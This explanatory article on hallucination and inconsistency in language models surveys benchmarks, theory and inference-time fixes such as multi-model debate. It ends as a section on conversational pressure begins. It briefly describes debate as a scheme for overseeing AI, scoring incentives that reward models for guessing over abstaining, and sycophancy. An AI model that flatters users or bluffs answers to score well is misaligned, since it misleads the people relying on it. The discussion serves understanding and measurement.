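# Reducing hallucination and inconsistency in language models at inference time through multi-model debate

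## Hallucination, inconsistency and correction without retraining

Large language models, the computer programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, produce text in reply to text. They answer fluently whether or not the answer is true, and the same model can answer the same question differently at different times. Multi-model debate is one way to reduce both faults without retraining the model. Several models, or several copies of one, answer a question, read one another's answers and answer again.

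Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give an example of hallucination and inconsistency occurring together. In May 2025 they asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, for the birthday of the first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, since Kalai's birthday is in the autumn. They also asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each gave a different title, year and university, and none of the titles or years was right.

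### How a model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the text so far to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary. Software converts the scores into probabilities, picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. This repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end of the answer, and no step checks whether the resulting statement is true.

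The pick usually involves chance. Sampling means drawing the next token at random according to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature, T, controls how strongly the draw favours the likeliest tokens. If token i has the score zᵢ, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% to three birthdays at a temperature of 1, treating each birthday as a single token for simplicity. At a temperature of 0.5 the probabilities become 65.8%, 23.7% and 10.5%, and near zero the software picks the first date practically every time. A low temperature makes answers more repeatable but not more accurate, because the most likely date may be wrong.

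The scores depend on the model's weights, the billions of numbers that developers set in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns the patterns of language from a large collection of text. In post-training, developers train it further to follow instructions and, they hope, to make fewer things up. Kalai and colleagues trace hallucination to statistical pressure in pretraining and to tests that reward guessing in post-training. Inference time is the period after both stages, when people use the model and its weights no longer change.

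Providers charge more per token for a model's output than for its input. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) lists GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. GPT-6.2 Sol costs $2 and $10. A question of 500 tokens with an answer of 1,000 tokens costs 4.4 cents on Astra and 1.1 cents on Sol. The reasoning that many models write before the visible answer also counts as output.

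### Two separate faults

A hallucination is a plausible but false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. Some hallucinations are factuality errors, which misstate facts about the world, as the invented birthdays do. Others are faithfulness errors, which depart from a supplied text, the instructions or the answer's own reasoning. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten independent trials it returned 2 or 3. The correct answer, 1, could be found by counting the letters in the question. Researchers often call errors that contradict the prompt intrinsic hallucinations, and errors that contradict the training data or external reality extrinsic hallucinations.

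Anyone who has the source text can use it to check for faithfulness errors, but checking for factuality errors requires evidence from outside the conversation.

Inconsistency means conflict between answers, whether across repeated runs, rewordings, turns of a conversation, related questions or different models. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured it on tasks that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. They wrote 544 prompts in families of four close variants and ran 18 models. The best five models got 96% to 98% of the prompts right on a single attempt, but averaged 85.8% on a stricter measure that required success across both repeated runs and the variants in a family. With several tries allowed, all five succeeded on every family, so they had the ability but didn't apply it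 consistently.

Those figures probably overstate how often a user would see such errors. Kelly and colleagues kept a seed prompt only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four tries, and 73% of the wrong answers concerned visual perception. There is still a real gap between answering correctly once and doing so every time, and a single accuracy figure does not show it.

Hallucination and inconsistency overlap but are different problems. If two answers to a factual question contradict each other, at least one is wrong, so disagreement is a useful warning. Agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is correct, because a model can return the same false date a hundred times. A method that only makes answers more uniform reduces inconsistency but may not remove any hallucinations.

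### Correction at inference time

Inference-time alignment means steering a model's outputs towards what people want from them, such as truthfulness, while the model is in use and without retraining it. The methods fall into five families, according to which part of the process they change:

- Prompting changes the input, for instance by asking for step-by-step reasoning, giving permission to decline, or adding documents that a search has found.
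- Repeated sampling draws several answers and selects among them; in its best-known form, self-consistency, the software samples answers independently from one model and keeps the most common.
- Changed decoding replaces the rule that picks each next token from the probabilities.
- Changed activations are edits to the numbers that pass through the network while it works, for example a push in a direction that researchers have found to go with true statements.
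- Several models can answer the same question, after which a vote, a further model or a debate settles on one answer.

Wang, Wang and Nie (2025), in *Review of Inference-Time Scaling Strategies*, treat methods from four of these families, all except activation editing, mostly as ways to use more computation when answering instead of during training. The families also differ in the access they need. Editing activations requires access to the model's internals, which companies that sell a model as an online service normally keep private. Prompting, repeated sampling and debate need only text input and output, so they work with any model a person can query.

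None of these methods writes new knowledge into the weights. Added documents can supply a fact that a model lacks, and so can a second model that has it. Several copies of one model, with no outside evidence, can only make better use of what that model already contains. This limits their ability to answer a question about Kalai's birthday much more than their ability to correct an arithmetic slip.

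### Two uses of the word "debate"

Du and colleagues (2023) proposed improving answers through debate, in which model instances propose and debate individual responses over several rounds "to arrive at a common final answer" (quoted in Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026). Research papers usually call this multi-agent debate. Some versions do not require the participants to agree at the end, and others have them argue against each other while a judge manages the exchange. In *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, a review of 141 studies of the method, Motger and colleagues found no widely accepted definition, so they required at least two AI agents to discuss the same task over multiple rounds, with room for opposing arguments. They excluded single models that review their own work, one-way feedback, and teams whose members each do a separate part of a job.

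A debater is one model instance in a debate, and a round is one pass in which every debater answers once. The debaters may be copies of one model (same-model debate) or different models (mixed-model debate). The final answer may come from a vote, a judge (a model that picks among the debaters' answers), or a synthesizer (which writes a new answer from them).

Debate is meant to let a debater that made a mistake correct itself after seeing a peer's sound derivation. This can fail if the debaters have correlated errors, meaning that they share mistakes more often than they would if they erred independently, because then no peer supplies the correction. It can also fail through conformity, where a debater adopts its peers' answer because they gave it rather than because of their reasoning.

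Debate also costs much more than a single answer. If three copies of GPT-6.2 Astra debate the 4.4-cent question above for two rounds, the first round costs 13.2 cents. In the second, each copy receives the question and all three earlier answers, 3,500 tokens in total, and writes another 1,000, which adds 20.4 cents across the three copies. The total is 33.6 cents, before any discount for repeated input. A user could instead draw seven independent answers from one copy for less money and keep the most common one. A fair test of debate therefore has to be an equal-budget comparison, in which debate and the alternative method may use the same number of tokens or model calls.

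*AI Safety via Debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes debate for a different purpose, to help people judge AI systems whose work they cannot check directly because the systems have become more capable than they are. Two AI agents take opposite sides of a question, each tries to win, and a human judge decides between them. The scheme relies on the assumption that a lie is harder to defend than to expose, which would let a judge recognise the better case even if they could never have found the answer alone. The debates were also intended as a way to train the agents.

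Debate for answers and debate for oversight have little in common beyond the name. In debate for answers, each debater starts with its own answer and may drop it, and the debate succeeds if the final answer is right more often. Debate for oversight may require a debater to argue for a falsehood, and it succeeds if the judge decides correctly more often than without the debate. An experiment in which three chatbots improve their arithmetic by reading each other's answers is therefore poor evidence that people could supervise a stronger system, and a failure of debate for oversight would not show that debate for answers is useless. The methods discussed from here on are forms of debate for answers.

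### Counting hallucinations

Whether any of these methods has reduced hallucination depends on the measure used. The simplest measure, the share of questions answered correctly, gives a false answer the same score as an abstention (declining to answer or saying that the answer is not known). Abstaining therefore never scores better than guessing, since even a wild guess has some chance of being right.

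*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test that counts the two separately. It comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and compares AI models. The test originally had 6,000 difficult questions in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering, each with one short answer. The model gets no documents or search tool, and is told to answer only if confident, since abstaining is better than a wrong answer. A second model then grades each reply. One question asks for the heating value of a type of coke, in million Btu per short ton to one decimal place, and the right answer is 24.8. A reply of "25" is partially correct, because it is accurate but not detailed enough. A reply of 28.0 is incorrect, and a reply that the exact value is uncertain counts as not attempted.

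With c correct answers, p partially correct, i incorrect and a abstentions, the three measures are:

- accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)
- hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)
- net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

Jackson and colleagues call the last one the Omniscience Index. It runs from −100 to 100, and at zero a model gives as many wrong answers as right ones. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right. It measures how often the model gives a wrong answer when it lacks the right one, but is easy to misread as the share of all answers that are false.

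Two imaginary systems that each face 100 questions, with no partially correct answers, show how far the measures can diverge.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 60 | 65 |
| Wrong | 10 | 30 |
| Declined | 30 | 5 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 65% |
| Hallucination rate | 10/40 = 25% | 30/35 = 86% |
| Net score | 50 | 35 |
| Wrong share of answers given | 10/70 = 14% | 30/95 = 32% |

System B is more accurate than System A but less reliable. Someone who acts on System B's answers will be misled about one time in three, compared with one time in seven for System A. If a debate turned System A into System B, any paper that reported only accuracy would show an improvement.

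The net score is based on the judgement that a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good. Under that rule, a model should answer whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. If a wrong answer were three times as bad, the threshold would rise to 75%. System B has 5 more right answers and 20 more wrong ones than the other system, so it ranks lower unless the user considers a wrong answer less than a quarter as bad as a right one is good.

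A model that declined every question would have a net score of zero and a hallucination rate of 0%. In 2025, that net score would have placed it fourth among the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested. The net score and hallucination rate therefore mean little unless they are reported with accuracy.

### Where leading models stand

In November 2025 the best net score was 4.8, from Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus, and only three models scored above zero. The highest accuracy was 39%. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that had become too easy or that it had made public, and corrected ambiguous ones. According to Artificial Analysis, the resulting version 1.1 has 3,000 questions, and most models score lower on it than on the old set. Scores from the two versions are not comparable, but comparing them would, if anything, understate the progress.

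As of December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads on two of the three measures in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67 at its highest reasoning setting. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was second to it on accuracy in November, according to Artificial Analysis. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4, Carbon and Argon, share the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the next lowest, 8%.

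The gap between Fable's accuracy and its net score means that it answers about 12 questions in 100 wrongly. Since it fails to answer 21 in 100 correctly, its hallucination rate must be near 57%, so when Fable lacks the answer, it gives a wrong one more often than not. The Gemini models do this only 4% of the time. But no model outside the Fable family has a net score above 64, which at that hallucination rate limits the Gemini models' accuracy to about 66%. They answer fewer questions correctly than Fable and leave more unanswered. Whether Fable or a Gemini model is preferable depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

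The same trade-off appears between successive versions of one model. On the older question set, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that accuracy rose from 65.4% for Claude Fable 5 to 67.2% for Fable 5.1, while the hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%. The net score works out at about 43 for both versions. The trade-off is not inevitable, since Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra cut the hallucination rate from its predecessor's 92% to 51% with no loss of accuracy.

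These scores measure factuality but not faithfulness, because the questions test recall without documents. They also provide little information about inconsistency, because each model answers each question only once. Jackson and colleagues repeated the original test ten times on a sample of models and found almost no change in the net score, but individual answers can change from run to run even when the net score stays the same.

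## Why language models state falsehoods

Language models repeat some of the errors in their training text. But Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model, meaning one that has been pretrained but not post-trained, would state falsehoods even if it had learned only from true statements. A separate argument, about how developers test models, explains why post-training has not removed the problem.

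### From judging statements to producing them

The proof links producing true statements to telling true statements from false ones. Suppose that all plausible statements fall into a set V of valid statements and a set E of errors. A base model gives each statement x a probability p̂(x). Its error rate, err, is the total probability it gives to the statements in E.

Kalai and colleagues call the judging task the Is-It-Valid problem. A classifier has to label each test statement valid or erroneous. The statement is equally likely to be a true one, drawn as often as it occurs in the training text, or an error, drawn uniformly from E. Any base model can serve as the classifier by labeling a statement valid if the probability it assigns to the statement, p̂(x), is greater than 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and erroneous otherwise. The threshold is the probability that each error would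 have if a model spread all its probability evenly over the errors.

The error rates on the two tasks obey the inequality

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V| / |E| − δ

- err_iiv is the share of test statements that the classifier mislabels.
- |V| / |E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of errors. It is usually small, because there are many more ways to be wrong than right.
- δ is the difference between the share of the model's own output that lies above the threshold and the share of the training text that does.

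The inequality follows from the classifier's two kinds of mistake. If the classifier accepts a false statement, the model gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|, so when the classifier accepts many errors, the model also produces many. If the classifier rejects much of the true text, the model has put too little probability on it, and the missing probability must be elsewhere. Rejected true statements together can hold at most |V|/|E| of it, δ covers any mismatch above the threshold, and the rest is on errors. The factor of 2 appears because true and false statements each make up half of the test, so the error rate on each is halved in err_iiv.

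If a person's birthday is absent from the training text, a model that has to name a date has no basis for preferring one, so it gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. That is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date. It mislabels all the true statements and none of the false ones, which makes err_iiv one half. Since no date is above the threshold, δ is zero, and the bound is 1 − 1/364, or 99.73%. The model's actual error rate, 364/365, is also 99.73%.

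Pretraining tends to keep δ small because it adjusts the weights to make the training text as probable as possible. If statements above the threshold made up 60% of the training text but only 50% of the model's output, raising all their probabilities together would make the model fit the text better, and training should make such a simple improvement. Kalai and colleagues call a model with a small δ calibrated, in the limited sense that its output matches the training text at this one threshold. They also reprint OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, in which the base model was well calibrated and the post-trained model was less so.

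### Facts that appear only once

The size of err_iiv depends on the kind of fact. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn from examples, but knowing a thousand people's birthdays doesn't help it predict the next person's. For such arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues derive a bound from the singleton rate, sr, which is the share of training examples whose question the training data answers exactly once.

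The idea goes back to a statistical estimate by Alan Turing. In a random sample, the share of items that appear only once is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. Suppose the training data contains 1,000 mentions of birthdays, and 200 of them concern people whose birthday appears only once. About one in five further mentions will then concern someone whose birthday is not in the data. A base model has no basis for choosing that person's date, but the text it imitates usually gives a date rather than an admission of ignorance, so the model gives a date too.

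That is why, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The full theorem subtracts some small terms. With N training examples and at least m wrong answers to every question, the following holds with a probability of at least 99%:

err ≥ sr − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

For birthdays m is 364, so the term containing m subtracts about half a percentage point. With a billion training examples the third term subtracts another half point, so the guaranteed error rate is about 19%, less δ. With only a million examples the third term grows to nearly 12 points and the guaranteed rate falls below 8%. The error rate also weights each question by how often it comes up. Albert Einstein's birthday, which models seldom get wrong, counts many times, while the birthday of someone whose only record is an obituary counts once.

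Other errors occur even when the training text contains everything the model needs. One example is miscounting the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which are harder to count because the model receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K rather than as eight letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and got the count right. An older example is the trigram model, which predicted each word from only the two before it. "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" both end in "out of", so the model makes the same prediction for both. Since the first should continue with "her mind" and the second with "his mind", it must be wrong at least half the time, however much text it learns from.

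Kalai and colleagues also attribute false statements to errors in the training text, problems that no computer can solve in a reasonable time (such as breaking a strong cipher), and questions unlike anything in the training text. They say the question of whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier may be rare enough to mislead some models.

### Why post-training leaves the guessing in place

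Post-training could teach a model to say that it does not know, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most of these tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention, so a model that is 30% confident of an answer can expect 0.3 points from guessing and none from abstaining.

A penalty for wrong answers can make guessing worse than declining to answer. For answering to raise the expected score only when confidence is above t, the penalty must be t/(1 − t) points. For a threshold of 75%, that is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (Kalai and colleagues mistakenly print 2 for this case; their own formula gives 3.) At 30% confidence, a guess is then worth 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 points on average, so the model does better to decline.

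| Confidence in the answer | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

Kalai and colleagues want the established tests to adopt such penalties and to state the threshold in every question. If the threshold is hidden, a model that often abstains does best when the penalty is heavy, while one that rarely abstains does best when it is light. If the question states the threshold, the same model can adjust how often it abstains and do well in both cases. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined marked answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit, but under its marking guide "I don't know" might still score below a fair answer that contained hallucinations.

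OpenAI's results on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, illustrate the effect. Kalai and colleagues report that o4-mini, the older of two small OpenAI models, answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined to answer 1%. The newer GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined to answer 52%. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers.

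The argument shows how a model should behave to get the highest score, but neither it nor a list of marking rules shows how strongly developers train for those scores. The incentive does not always lead a model to guess, since GPT-5-thinking-mini declined to answer two-thirds of the SimpleQA questions that it did not answer correctly. A search tool does not remove the incentive, because a guess still scores better than an abstention whenever the search finds nothing.

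### When the right answer loses inside the model

A model that gives a wrong answer may still have had the right one. Each layer of a language model updates a long list of numbers called the internal state. After the last layer, the model computes a score for each token by combining the final state with a fixed list of numbers for that token. Researchers can apply a similar calculation to the state at an earlier layer to see which tokens already score highest.

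In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) gave eight open-weight models of 1 to 8 billion weights 500 questions each from PopQA, a factual question set. They counted a failure when the first token of the right answer did not have the highest final score among tokens containing letters or digits. For each failure, they examined the middle layers with three decoding methods. They counted the right token as readable if it scored higher there than up to eight decoys, which were the first tokens of answers to other questions of the same type.

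Between 23% and 43% of failures were readable, depending on the model and the method, but all three methods agreed on only 10% to 16%. As a control, Ruscio and Thompson trained one of the decoders on randomly chosen "right" answers, and it still flagged 10% to 15% of failures as readable. The properly trained version flagged 14 to 21 percentage points more, so the effect is real, but some of the readable cases are probably due to chance.

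Ruscio and Thompson explain the failures with the selection margin, which is the final score of the right token minus that of the highest-scoring wrong token. If the right token scores 11 and a wrong one scores 13, the margin is −2 and the model picks the wrong token, whatever its middle layers contained. Part of the wrong token's lead often doesn't depend on the question. When they averaged the final state over all 500 questions, the average already favoured the chosen wrong token in 67% to 82% of failures, and it tended to favour tokens that are common in ordinary text. Frequency was only a small part of the problem, though, since removing the component of the state associated with it put the right token first in just 2% to 5% of failures.

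Changing the final state directly worked much better. Each token has its own direction in the space of possible states, and its score rises as the final state moves along that direction. Ruscio and Thompson set the final state's component along the right token's direction to the median value from questions the model had answered correctly. This put the right token first in 83% to 92% of failures. Adjusting only the rival token's component did so in 3% to 8%, and a random change of the same size did so in at most 0.6%. On five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights, setting the right token's component put it first in 47% to 85% of failures.

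Readable failures were harder to repair than unreadable ones. When Ruscio and Thompson paired readable and unreadable failures with similar margins, the push repaired the readable ones 7 to 16 points less often under one of the decoding methods, although in three of the eight models the difference could be chance. A trace of the answer in the middle layers is therefore not a sign that the model was close to giving it.

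A correct first token also does not guarantee a correct answer. When the models wrote complete answers after the push, only 31% to 38% of the former failures were correct. The push acts once, and every later token depends on new internal states that it does not control. The first token may also fit several names. If the right answer is "George Eliot", a model pushed to produce "George" can still write "George Orwell".

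The push cannot be a remedy, because it requires knowing the right answer in advance. A second experiment is more relevant to methods that work through text alone. For each model, Ruscio and Thompson found 18 to 45 pairs of prompts where the model got a fact right with one layout or instruction line and wrong with another. Copying the internal state from the successful prompt into the failing one, about three-quarters of the way through the layers, made the right token the top prediction in 56% to 89% of cases. Copying a state from a different question did so in at most 12% of cases. The wording around a question can therefore determine whether a fact the model has learned appears in its answer.

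### Facts that a model has but does not use

*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in larger models by looking only at their answers. In one example, a person wants to go to a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking, which usually goes with short distances, even though the car has to be at the car wash.

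Hu and colleagues' main test has 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question gives a description that fits both people and adds one fact that rules out one of them. They tested models from four families, each at two reasoning settings and without search. When the models saw only the two names and the description, they chose the wrong scientist in 2.5% to 37.2% of cases. When the prompt also contained both scientists' profiles, the error rate was at most 3.4%, and six of the eight set-ups made no errors.

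Hu and colleagues also asked about the underlying facts separately, with one question about each scientist. In 36% to 80% of the errors, the model had answered both questions correctly, and in at most 5.5% it had answered both incorrectly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 at its low reasoning setting, for instance, answered both correctly for 76% of the pairs but still chose the wrong scientist in 19% of those.

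A second set of 500 questions about everyday choices, similar to the car wash question, produced error rates from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek. The prompts included the condition that decided the answer, so missing knowledge was an even less likely explanation for these errors. Gemini had helped to write the questions about scientists, so its low error rate on them is hard to compare with the other models' rates. Models in every family got comparisons wrong after answering the parts correctly, so that finding does not depend on how the models rank.

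Hu and colleagues' explanation is less secure than the finding. They propose that models err when an association that is frequent in the training text overrides the rarer one needed to answer the question. Their proof assumes that the prompt does not change the relative weight of the two candidates, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. They also could not inspect the commercial models' training data. When they tested the simplest version of the idea, that models prefer the more famous scientist, they found the opposite, since every set-up made fewer errors when the wrong candidate was the more famous one. They suggest that particular associations, such as a person's link to a prize or university, cause the errors.

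Such errors are also hard to spot from the outside because models often make them confidently. Hu and colleagues tested several detectors on a small Llama model's answers. Detectors that rely on uncertainty or disagreement between repeated answers scored 0.53 to 0.58, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A checker that could compare the answer with both profiles scored 0.99. For this kind of error, a debater with the relevant documents is likely to be more useful than one without them.

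Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, tested general and medical models on medical questions designed to provoke hallucinations. Step-by-step reasoning and added search results each reduced the hallucination rate, but neither brought it close to zero. Newer models such as o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 performed better to begin with and improved moderately but consistently when simply asked to reason step by step. Search helped less when a model had trouble reconciling what it retrieved with what it had learned in training. The gains from reasoning suggest that models make some medical errors despite having the relevant knowledge, but they do not show what share of the remaining errors are of this kind.

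### Is hallucination inevitable?

Many writers have argued that language models will always hallucinate. Some of the support for this comes from *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), which proved an earlier version of the result about facts that appear once. It showed that a calibrated model must hallucinate at roughly the rate of the missing mass, which is the probability that a new statement from the same source as the training text does not appear in that text.

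That theorem covers a model that produces statements without a prompt and cannot decline to answer. Kalai and colleagues later added prompts and the answer "I don't know", which they count as valid, and concluded that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. As a counterexample to the general claim, they describe a system that never hallucinates. It has a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and it replies that it does not know unless the question is in the database or is a well-formed calculation.

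The bound does not force such a system to make errors, because the system is not calibrated. Suppose a model answers "I don't know" when asked for the unknown birthday from the earlier example, while the training text always gives a date. That answer makes up all of the model's output above the threshold and none of the training text, so δ is 1. The classifier still rejects the right date, so err_iiv is still one half, and the bound drops to slightly below zero, which makes an error rate of zero possible.

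Giving up calibration in this sense means only that the model declines to answer more often than the people who wrote its training text did. It does not make the model's reported confidence less accurate. The model can still answer if, and only if, its chance of being right exceeds a stated threshold, which Kalai and colleagues call behavioural calibration.

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, asked whether giving up calibration is always enough, and found that within the Kalai–Vempala framework it is not. They define innovation as giving any probability to statements absent from the training data. The framework treats everything in the training data as true, so a model that never innovates cannot hallucinate. They proved that a model that does innovate almost certainly hallucinates. Let g(U) be the probability that the model gives to unseen statements, g(H) the probability that it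 gives to false ones, K the largest possible number of facts and |U| the number of unseen statements. Then, with a probability of at least 1 − ε,

g(H) ≥ g(U) · (1 − K / (ε|U|))

If K/|U| is one in a million and ε is 1%, at least 99.99% of the probability the model assigns to new statements goes to false ones.

The refinement also shows that more data alone cannot eliminate hallucination in a model that innovates. Under the same assumptions, the original bound weakens as the training data grows and eventually guarantees nothing, so it left open the possibility that enough data would end hallucination. Kalai and Vempala ruled this out only with an additional assumption, which Das and Srivastava did not need.

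The result depends heavily on one remaining assumption, that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. This is reasonable for the birthdays of strangers but not for arithmetic. If the sum 4,817 + 2,366 is absent from the training data, the assumption makes 7,183 and 7,184 equally likely answers, although addition gives 7,183. Similarly, the calculator in the counterexample produces new statements that are all true. The theorem therefore applies to guesses about arbitrary facts, not to answers that a system can derive or look up.

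Das and Srivastava suggest that feedback on whether outputs are true could reduce hallucination while innovation continues. Their experiment is weak evidence about modern systems, since it used very simple word-prediction models trained on 2,350 customer reviews. They found that the share of new text closely tracked the share of hallucinations, but they counted a text as a hallucination if a judge thought it could not be a review, which has little to do with whether a statement is true.

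A system that must answer every question about rarely recorded facts will therefore state falsehoods, however many copies of the model join the debate. A system that may decline to answer can avoid this, but it will leave unanswered some questions that it would have guessed correctly.

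## Why a model's answers disagree with one another

A model that lacks a fact may invent a different answer each time, but its answers can also conflict when it has the fact. Software picks each token partly by chance, using probabilities the model computes. Those probabilities depend on the wording of the question and earlier parts of the conversation, and rounding during the computation can change them slightly. The model also works out each answer separately, without checking it against its answers to related questions.

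### Random sampling

At any temperature above zero, two runs can sample different tokens from the same probabilities. Each token depends on the ones before it, so one different token can lead to a different argument and conclusion.

The three different wrong dates that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Adam Kalai's birthday fit this pattern. A model that gave all 365 dates the same probability would name three different dates 99.2% of the time (364/365 × 363/365). DeepSeek's probabilities were probably less even, but no date was likely enough to come up twice.

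Even across many samples, a model's most common answer to a prompt can vary. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) compares two sets of 50 answers that GPT-4.1-mini gave to the same prompt. The most common answer differed between the sets in 40% of cases from GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, and in 82% of cases from AIME, a mathematics competition. The two sets came from different experimental conditions, so chance may not explain all of the difference.

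A model's explanations can conflict too. *Performance of GPT-4o and Claude in Medical Ethics Scenarios* describes a case in which a child refuses chemotherapy against her family's wishes. In one session, GPT-4o wrote that calling in an ethics committee would be premature until someone had assessed whether the child could make her own decision. In another, it argued for calling in the committee. Each explanation sounds reasonable by itself, so a fluent argument is weak evidence that the model would reach the same conclusion again.

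### Differences at temperature zero

Identical requests often produce different answers even at temperature zero, because computers round numbers and the rounding depends on the order of the calculation. For example, if a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because it rounds the sum to 10²⁰. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces most of the variation to the way servers group requests. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is. The software may split long sums differently for different batch sizes, which changes the rounding and therefore the token scores, and can change the answer a user receives.

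The lab gave Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the lab changed the calculations so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch size, all 1,000 texts matched. The change slowed processing from 26 to 42 seconds in a speed test with a smaller model.

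Rounding can change which token a model picks only when two tokens are nearly tied in probability. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, show a case in which "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in one run, while in another "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. Near-ties occur many times when a model writes out long reasoning, and an early change can alter everything that follows.

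Yuan and colleagues ran four small models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. With the usual 16-bit numbers, the accuracy of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on AIME had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the 12 set-ups. The standard deviation was below 2 points for the two models without long reasoning. With 32-bit numbers, which are more precise, the variation on this test disappeared. AIME has only 30 questions a year, so each is worth 3.3 points and a few changed answers can shift the accuracy by a large percentage.

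### Wording and the order of options

Ruscio and Thompson found that wording can decide whether a model gives the right answer. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on 13 models at temperature zero. GPT-4.1-mini paraphrased the questions, and two automatic checks discarded any paraphrases that seemed to change the meaning. Human annotators agreed that 92% to 98% of a sample had exactly the same meaning as the original questions, so a few of the conflicting answers may be due to paraphrases that changed the question.

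Rewording the questions usually changed average accuracy by no more than 5 percentage points, but individual answers were much less stable. GPT-4.1 answered 38.3% of SimpleQA questions correctly in their original wording and 38.4% by majority across the wordings. These totals were close because gains on some questions cancelled losses on others. The grade (correct, incorrect or not attempted) differed between the original and the majority for 13.9% of questions, and 29.7% of questions received more than one grade. Among the 13 models, these two figures were as high as 23% and 47%.

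For some models, about 30% more of the questions had a right answer under at least one wording than under the original. Some of those answers will be lucky guesses, since each extra wording gives the model another attempt. When Faghih and colleagues had models paraphrase a question before answering it, GPT-4.1's share of right answers rose from 39.4% to 41.8%, and its share of wrong answers barely changed. Qwen3-8B's right answers rose from 2.7% to 4.0%, but its wrong answers rose from 48.3% to 76.3% because it declined to answer far less often.

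The order of the options also affects a model's answers to multiple-choice questions. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) describes a question about the type of energy a radiator gives off, with the options heat, light, solar and electrical. Phi-3-mini, a small model, answered "A" under all four orderings tested, so it was right only when "heat" came first. A preference for certain letters explains only part of this effect. In *Consider, Then Choose* (2026), shuffling all 20 options of a question changed 17.8% of Qwen3-8B's answers. Shuffling only the options that the model had practically ruled out, which left the plausible ones in place, still changed 15.3%.

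Stronger models are less sensitive to the order of answer options. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports that shuffling the options of law school admission questions changed 0.5% to 6.2% of the leading models' answers and 25% to 30% of the small models'. Order can also affect whether a model answers at all. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) reports that on a test of social bias, moving the options switched the model between answering and abstaining on 7.8% of questions.

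### Pressure in conversation

A model bases each reply on the whole conversation so far, including the user's mistakes. A false claim or an objection from the user can therefore change how likely the model is to give a particular answer, even without new evidence. Training may strengthen the effect, because people who rate answers sometimes prefer agreement to accuracy. Researchers call a model's tendency to agree with the user sycophancy.

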